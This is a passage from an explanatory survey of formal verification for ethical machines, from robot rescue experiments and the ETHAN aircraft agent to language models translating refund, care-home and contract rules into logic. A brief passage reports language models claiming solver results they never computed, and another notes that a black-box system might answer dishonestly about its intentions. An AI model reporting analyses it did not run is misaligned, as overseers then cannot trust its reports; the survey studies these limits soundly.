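The grid keeps the model finite and small, but changing course on it takes no time. A robot in the model therefore cannot lose a rescue by hesitating, which is the cause of the most common serious failure.

A more realistic model might have revealed the dithering. If movement had taken several steps in the model, and Dennis and colleagues had used the checker to test whether at least one human always survives when the robot could have saved one, a run in which the robot dithered would have been a counterexample. They would have had to think of testing this property, but they could have checked it without 33 runs on real robots.

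### ETHAN and the failed brakes

Dennis and Fisher had already used model checking on ETHAN, a program that chooses plans for an unmanned aircraft when its normal ones fail. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built ETHAN as a "beliefs, desires and intentions" agent. In this common design, a program stores the information it treats as true, its long-term goals and the goals it is currently pursuing, and uses rules about them to choose its actions.

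In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A planner generates three routes and marks the ethical concerns each might violate. Each concern has a rank, and a higher rank means a more serious violation.

| Route | What the aircraft might hit or damage |
|---|---|
| Left | itself (1), runway lights (2) |
| Right | itself (1), a member of staff (3) |
| Straight on | a manned aircraft (4) |

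ETHAN first compares each plan's gravest violation. If two plans tie, it compares how many violations they have at each rank. It chooses the left turn, which violates two concerns, over going straight on, which violates only one, because that one concern is graver than either of the two.

A plan that breaks a rule could disrupt the reasoning in the hospital example, but it does not here, because ETHAN counts a violation against the plan instead of treating it as a contradiction among its axioms. Every concern always applies, but the agent may violate one when every other plan is worse.

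*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) reports a proof that the agent chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". Those beliefs include the marks on the plans. The earlier prototype used a stand-in planner, with routes and marks that the researchers had written for each scenario.

The ranks are also axioms. The program listing in the earlier paper numbers the four concerns in the opposite order from the text, giving 4 to damage to the aircraft itself and 1 to hitting a manned aircraft. Under the paper's definition, an aircraft using those numbers would fly straight on. The paper reports that it turned left, so the error is probably only in the listing. But an agent with the reversed ranks would still pass a check that it obeys its policy.

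### What the simpler logic leaves out

The consequence engine and ETHAN reason about a finite list of named things, without quantifiers. Checking a model with finitely many states always finishes in principle, whereas a search for a proof in the Rensselaer group's DCEC may never end. The engineers also do the checking in advance, so the robot only compares scores or ranks and never waits for a prover.

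In the two trolley scenarios, only the DCEC program distinguishes diverting the trolley from pushing P3 in front of it. The consequence engine would add up the danger to humans, rate one death as better than two, and act in both scenarios. ETHAN, with a single concern about harming people, would rate acting and doing nothing as equally bad in both, because it records whether a plan violates a concern but not how badly.

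In *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015), Winfield himself accepts a philosopher's judgement that his robot attends to only one kind of moral consideration, the consequences of actions. He calls it an "ethical zombie" because it has to follow its built-in rules and cannot justify what it did.

Designers could give ETHAN another concern, such as "do not use a death as a means". The planner, which the proof does not cover, would then have to do the hard moral reasoning of working out which plans violate it.

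A simple logic can do some of that reasoning itself. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a version of the doctrine of double effect in propositional logic. It treats one event as the cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first, which is enough to detect that a harm serves as a means. But the designers have to list the intended effects of each action in a table, while DCEC can derive an intention from what an agent believes about its duties. Because propositional logic has no quantifiers, the designers also need a new symbol for every new person or object. For a household with a few rooms and a short list of actions, this extra work may be reasonable in exchange for a procedure that always reaches an answer.

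### Deciding in time

Dennis and Fisher surveyed ethical machines and concluded that they must often do complex reasoning in real time. How much time they have depends on the job. A program that advises a committee may have minutes, and one that mediates between a patient and a caregiver has longer than a robot trying to prevent an accident. Dennis and Fisher found that most of the systems involved some compromise for speed.

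Winfield and colleagues report that the robot's own computer was too weak to run the simulator, so a laptop ran it over a wireless link at about 600 times real time. In half a second the laptop could simulate 300 seconds, enough to look ten seconds ahead for each of 30 actions. Testing destinations all over the arena would have taken too long, so the researchers picked 30 points around the hole and the goal. With a more detailed simulator that ran at 60 times real time, the robot could have compared only three actions before its next decision.

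Choosing among the results took negligible time. If A had checked each action as slowly as the Rensselaer program checked the trolley switch, H would have travelled at least 15 centimetres before A finished checking the first of its 30 actions.

Dennis and Fisher's other practical requirements make it harder for the machine to decide quickly. It has to weigh several ethical considerations at once, draw on different kinds of evidence, explain its decisions and be verifiable. It must also be proactive, suggesting ethical actions as well as vetoing bad ones. The first Bristol robot found actions to suggest by testing every point on its short list. A later version, by Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), ran on Nao robots and tested only a few options, which the robot's ordinary control system had to supply.

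### The verified layer on walking robots

The two groups brought proof and physical robots closer together in 2019. *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, by Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, describes an ethical layer that generates its own rescue plans. When a simulation predicts that a human will come too close to danger, a planner proposes three points on the human's path where the robot could step in. A decision module then ranks all the options by Asimov's laws. The researchers chose these laws for their familiarity and simplicity, not because they think robots should follow them. An "ethical black box" records the beliefs and comparisons behind each choice.

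The researchers wrote the module's rules in Python for the robot and used a translator to turn them into a form AJPF could check. This is an improvement on their 2015 work, in which the code they verified and the code on the robots were separate programs. They call the result the first robot controller with formally verified ethical reasoning.

The experiments used two Nao robots in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena with one safe object and one dangerous one. In the self-preservation test, the robot's goal was the dangerous object, but it went to the safe one instead. Other tests covered obedience and rescue. The paper presents one run of each test as typical of several and gives no success rates. None of the tests put two humans in danger, so they do not show whether the new design would dither between them.

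The layer made a decision about once a second, and the Nao that stood in for the human walked at 2 centimetres per second, half the speed of its rescuer. A person walking at a metre per second would cover 50 times as much ground between decisions.

The model checker tried only cases with two or three options (Dennis and Fisher 2024). For each pair of options and each law, it considered three possibilities: the first option is better, the second is better, or they are equal. Three options make three pairs, so with three laws there are 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations. But a rescue on the physical robot involves five options, the two objects and the three interception points. Five options make ten pairs and 3³⁰ combinations, or about 200 trillion, although many of these are impossible because their preferences are circular.

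The deductive method has an advantage here. The module selects an option only if it beats every other option when they are compared on each law in order, and a short proof could establish the consequences of this rule for any number of options.

The checker also accepted the result of each comparison without examining the code that decides whether one option keeps the human further from danger than another. A robot with that comparison backwards would therefore have passed. The repository copy of the paper contains this mistake in its printed definition, which has the robot prefer the option that brings the human closer to danger and so contradicts the explanation beside it. But the robot's behaviour in the self-preservation test suggests that the program made the comparisons correctly.

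Bremner and colleagues claim that the robot's actions are "taken for the right reasons", given its beliefs. They do not claim to have proved that it always does the right thing, because they consider such a proof impossible in an unpredictable world. Their claim is narrower than the guarantee the Rensselaer group has sometimes promised, and the evidence supports it better.

### Checking the rules as well as the program

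A verified program can still carry out bad rules. In their 2024 paper, Dennis and Fisher therefore separate two kinds of property that engineers should check. One is that the program follows its ethical theory, for example by always choosing the least bad option. The other is that the rules give acceptable answers in particular scenarios.

They illustrate the need for the second with the smart home that kept its lights off. Its designers had valued the electricity at −1 and the family's safety at +10, so the balance favoured evacuation. But the lights were a means to the escape, and the doctrine rules out harmful means, however small the harm. Dennis and Fisher doubt that showing the model to the people affected would have revealed the problem, because each line looks sensible. The researchers could not agree on a remedy when they first published the system. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards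 recording the electricity as a separate result of the lights being on, which would make it a side effect.

One simple scenario check involved an aircraft that had to make an emergency landing. The researchers listed four possible sites: an empty field, an empty public road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. The model checker went through every combination of available sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft would land on the road only if the empty field was unavailable. The researchers had to decide beforehand which landing was right, which is easy here but impossible for dilemmas on which people disagree.

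Others have continued this work. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) discusses the verified consequence engine among earlier ethical machines that were formally evaluated. *Specification and Analysis of Ethical Requirements in Autonomous Systems* (2026), presented at a formal methods conference that May, uses abstract state machines, which describe mathematically how a system moves from one state to the next.

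Dennis and Fisher also consider machines that learn their users' values after delivery, so a check at the factory could not cover those values. They suggest that such a machine could store what it learns as explicit rules, verify the rules again against standard scenarios whenever they change, and alert someone if a user's preferences conflict with ordinary ethics.

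## Language models as translators: from written rules to formulas

In almost every system described so far, people wrote the formulas by hand. Large language models can now translate written rules into formulas, a task researchers call autoformalization. If the models did this accurately, a hospital could formalize its whole rulebook without requiring the people who know the rules to learn logic.

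*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that over 90 per cent of the formulas language models write in a common temporal logic are grammatically correct. It also reports that the formulas match the meaning of the text much less reliably.

### From a refund policy to a verdict

Amazon Web Services offers a public service called Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), which checks a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, uses the airline Ryanair's refund policy as a worked example. The results are Amazon's own evaluation of its product.

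The policy begins with a broad rule that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund. Another part of the document lists exceptions, including denied boarding. ARc splits the document into passages, and a language model turns each one into variables, with English descriptions, and rules about them. If a rule is malformed, ARc returns the error message and the model tries again. In simplified notation, two of the rules were:

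FlightOperated ∧ ¬Travelled → ¬Refund

DeniedBoarding → Refund

People can then review the rules in logic or in English, though ARc does not require this. The English sentences are built from fixed templates, so that no language model can introduce a new mistake. ARc also checks for unused variables and contradictory rules, and reviewers can test the rules with questions whose answers are known.

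Suppose an airline denied a customer boarding on a flight that operated, and a chatbot tells her she can have a refund. Three language models separately translate this exchange into a premise, FlightOperated ∧ ¬Travelled ∧ DeniedBoarding, and a conclusion, Refund. By default, ARc continues only if all three translations agree.

An SMT solver then compares the exchange with the policy. This is a program that determines whether a set of formulas, which may include arithmetic, can all be true together. It can return four main verdicts:

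| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Impossible | The premise contradicts the policy rules |
| Invalid | The rules and the premise imply that the conclusion is false |
| Valid | The rules and the premise imply the conclusion |
| Satisfiable | They imply neither |

ARc returned "impossible" here because the rules contradict each other: the first implies that the customer gets no refund, and the second implies that she does. ARc checks for contradictions before it checks whether an answer is valid. Otherwise it could prove any answer about her, since every statement follows from a contradiction.

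The verdict led the reviewers to the mistake in the first rule, which ignored the exceptions elsewhere in the document. The solver could expose this mistake only because the language model had translated both passages. If the model had missed the exception, ARc would have had only the first rule to work from and would have proved that the chatbot's correct answer was wrong.

The review took several hours of work, partly because some questions were about the policy itself. For example, the policy offers a refund after a delay of at least five hours but doesn't make clear whether passengers who took the delayed flight are eligible.

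### The curtain rule

A missing exception can do more harm in a rule about care. SLEEC rules state social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms for a machine in a fixed pattern: when something happens, the machine should respond in a certain way, unless some condition holds, in which case it should do something else. Philosophers, lawyers and other experts draft the rules from general principles and revise any that conflict with what the machine can do. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) describes the process from identifying the norms to verifying the finished agent.

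The standard example concerns a robot in a nursing home. When a user asks it to open the curtains, it should open them, unless the user is undressed, in which case it should leave them closed and say why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it should open them. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translated this into three formulas:

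1. a ∧ d → o
2. a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s
3. a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o

Here a means the user asks, d means the user is dressed, and h means the user is highly distressed. The other letters stand for duties: o is the duty to open the curtains, n is the duty not to open them, and s is the duty to say why.

The word "unless" is difficult to translate. Troquard and colleagues take "p unless q" to mean only "if not q, then p", not "p if and only if not q". Their example is that someone who says Ana will come to a meeting unless she is in Rome can add, without contradiction, that she might join remotely from there. Under the "if and only if" reading, the first exception would forbid opening the curtains for anyone undressed, so the second could never apply. However, the weaker reading makes "p unless q" equivalent to "p or q", and *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) objects that treating "unless" as "or" leads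 to logical inconsistencies.

Suppose a language model drops the last exception, so line 2 becomes a ∧ ¬d → n ∧ s and line 3 disappears. A user who is undressed and highly distressed asks the robot to open the curtains.

1. a ∧ ¬d, from the request and the camera.
2. a ∧ ¬d → n ∧ s, the mistranslated rule.
3. n ∧ s, from lines 1 and 2.

The proof is valid, but the robot refuses a request that the original rule requires it to grant. The solver reports no error because the formulas are consistent.

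Another plausible mistake is to translate the exceptions separately, as a ∧ ¬d → n ∧ s and a ∧ h → o. For the same user, the robot then has both a duty to open the curtains and a duty not to. The solver still finds no contradiction, because it treats o and n as unrelated variables. Someone would have to add the axiom ¬(o ∧ n) for it to detect the conflict.

| User who asks | Correct rule | Last exception dropped | Exceptions translated separately |
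|---|---|---|---|
| Dressed | open | open | open |
| Undressed and calm | leave closed, say why | leave closed, say why | leave closed, say why |
| Undressed and highly distressed | open | leave closed, say why | open, but also leave closed and say why |

A reviewer who tested only the first two cases would find nothing wrong with either translation. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) avoids the conflict in the last column by giving the last exception priority, but this does not help if that exception is missing.

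Language models can also help the people who check the rules. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) uses them to explain to non-technical reviewers the inconsistencies that a model checker finds. This would help with conflicting duties that the checker has found, but not with the shortened rule, which contains no inconsistency.

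Even with the correct formulas, the robot's conclusion depends on how it handles missing facts. Troquard and colleagues also wrote the rule as logic programs, in which any statement that can't be proved counts as false. If the camera reports nothing about the user's clothes or mood, the user counts as undressed and calm, and the curtains stay closed. The three formulas alone would imply only that the robot ought either to open the curtains or to leave them closed.

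### How often the translations are right

An and colleagues tested ARc's accuracy on 563 answers to questions about 59 documents, without letting anyone correct its formulas first. People had written and labelled the original answers, and the researchers made most of the faulty ones by altering these, for example by removing a condition. ARc judged each answer three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions.

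ARc approved 169 correct answers and 10 faulty ones. An and colleagues report this as 99.4 per cent "soundness" because they count the 10 wrong approvals as a share of all decisions. A checker that approved nothing would score 100 per cent, and they acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention. For a robot that acts only on approval, the share of approvals that are wrong matters more, and here it was about one in 18. ARc also failed to approve 962 correct answers, so a robot with the same error rates would take only about one in seven permitted actions.

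Human review improved the results on the refund policy. Without it, ARc approved 11 of 44 correct answers and 2 of 18 faulty ones. With it, ARc approved 20 correct answers and no faulty ones. But the test included only 18 faulty answers, so a checker that generally approves 15 per cent of faulty answers would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of approving none of them.

Contracts appear to be harder. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) used clauses from real confidentiality agreements. The system had to label each clause as implying a statement, contradicting it or doing neither. Two annotators agreed on 81 per cent of the labels, and a logician settled the rest. The table shows how often five language models were right with each of three methods.

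| Model | Answers directly | Writes formulas, then answers itself | Writes formulas for a solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Always giving the most common answer would have been right 48 per cent of the time. The solver reasons correctly, so the low scores in the last column mostly reflect faults in the formulas and code it received. The large differences between models suggest that better models may remove some of these faults.

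Better models will still have to handle assumptions that contracts don't state. One clause covers information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded". Most readers would take this to include spoken information, but a solver can reach that conclusion only if the model adds an axiom that speech is a form of disclosure. A model that is free to add axioms may also add some that the contract does not support, and Wang and colleagues found that the models often introduced unstated assumptions.

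### Which mistakes the solver catches

A solver can compare two formulas, but it cannot compare a formula with an English sentence. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) therefore had a language model translate a rule into a formula, the formula back into English, and that English into a second formula. A solver then checked whether the two formulas were equivalent.

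They tried this with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. The two formulas agreed for 45 to 67 per cent of the rules, depending on the model and the field of law. When each model diagnosed and repaired its own mistakes, agreement rose to between 79 and 86 per cent. Repeated repairs failed for some rules, including some with exceptions. In some of the rules with exceptions, the English version restated the exception as a positive rule, and the second formula then reversed the exception's meaning.

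One author judged 25 of the formulas without knowing the solver's verdicts. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 captured the rule's meaning, but so did 8 of the 11 that had failed. The other four were mostly right but had one detail wrong. So a failed check is often a false alarm. The check also misses any mistake that affects both formulas. If the first translation drops the last exception from the curtain rule, the English version will lack it too, and the second formula will probably match the first.

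*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a preprint from the company Corners, examines faults in rules that control AI agents, which are language models that can act through software tools, for example to change a booking. A language model proposed rules based on two customer-service policies, one for an airline and one for retail. Of these rules, 37 per cent of the airline set and 13 per cent of the retail set had structural defects. One rule blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the tools the agent needed to log the customer in. A simple program found such defects by comparing each rule with a list of the tools, without a solver.

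That program could not detect when a rule meant the opposite of what was intended. A telephone company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before they sent a payment request, but the resulting rule prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by applying the rule to recorded conversations. In the conversations that had gone well, it would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests.

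A solver may miss this kind of mistake too. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives an example in which reversing a "greater than" sign changes what a formula means but not the solver's verdict.

### Reading a system's intentions

Some principles also apply to what an agent intends, so checking its actions is not enough. In 2017, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord considered how to apply the doctrine of double effect to systems that are not built on logic. They imagined two self-driving cars that each had to hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but the second car had learned to like killing dogs and intended to do so whenever it could. The cars had the same options and assigned the same utilities, yet only the first complied with the doctrine.

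An inspector cannot work out a system's intentions from its utilities. Most people value winning a million dollars highly, but they do not intend to win it because they don't expect to succeed. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord therefore require a system to be at least a "gray box", meaning that an inspector must be able to read at any moment what the system intends and what it is prohibited from doing.

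A conventional planner can meet this requirement fairly easily, because its designers give it an explicit goal and can also rank actions as forbidden, neutral or obligatory. A system that only maximizes a reward would need more changes, because its designers would have to divide each state into good and bad effects and specify which states are its goals.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that a complete black box is impossible to verify. An inspector could ask it what it intends, but would have to rely on it to answer honestly.

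A language model can answer such a question fluently, but there is reason to be cautious about its answer. In 2026, Wang and colleagues found that all five models they studied sometimes reported the result of a formal analysis without having run the solver, and that these results could contradict the solver's. Their study did not examine intentions.

For simpler rules, designers can avoid relying on the model's claims. The system that Yu and colleagues built accepts facts only from tools and users, so an agent cannot get a payment approved by claiming that the customer has confirmed it. This is enough to check for a confirmation, but not to find out what the agent intends. Users can also lie, as they did to the soda-can robot.

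### Which objections become easier to answer

Automatic translation makes the toy-scenarios objection easier to answer. An and colleagues ran ARc on a 274-page document and obtained 1,467 rules, compared with 39 formulas in the larger trolley scenario. They do not report how many of the rules were correct. The source texts are also better tests than the Rensselaer demonstrations in one respect, because airlines and the Texas legislature did not write them to suit a prover. But the tests with AI agents used simulated customer service, and none of these studies involved a robot in a hospital.

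Language models also reduce the work of formalization, but people still do some of it. Amrollahi and colleagues wrote some of their nearly 200 predicates by hand, and Yu and colleagues had to prepare 34 predicates and specify which tools affected them.

Speed is less of a problem for rules like these. The solver answered every query about Texas law in under a second, and the system for AI agents takes microseconds. ARc takes 5 to 15 seconds per answer, mainly because it calls several language models. But none of these systems' published examples has operators for belief or intention, so their speed is not evidence that a prover for DCEC would be fast enough.

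Translating rules into formulas with a language model does not make grounding easier. Even with a perfect translation of the curtain rule, the robot still needs a way to determine whether the user is undressed or highly distressed. A vision-language model could be used for this, but it would be prone to the kinds of error already described. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) adds that words such as "sensitive" and "harmful" depend on context in ways that formal policy languages cannot express.

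Whether a formula matches the written rule now depends on a language model. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that a model may omit a clause, invent a rule or misstate a condition. A proof may not rule out these errors. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model writes a specification based on a policy, then writes a checking program and a proof that the program meets the specification. The proof does not show that the specification matches the policy.

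People still choose the rules. Whoever wrote the curtain rule decided that severe distress outweighs privacy, and a faithful translation preserves that decision whether or not it is right. Translation can also hide a choice. A person formalizing Ryanair's policy on delays has to decide whether it covers passengers who took the flight, and may ask the airline. A language model may pick one reading without asking, and the overseers will not know there was a choice unless they compare the formula with the text.

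Designers therefore keep people involved. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), a program flags suspicious rules, and a person reviews them before the policy takes effect. For safety-critical uses such as medical devices and autonomous systems, Amrollahi and colleagues advise against using even the formulas that pass their check unless an expert in formal methods has reviewed them independently. A hospital that followed this advice would still need such an expert to review its robot's rules, even if a language model had written them.
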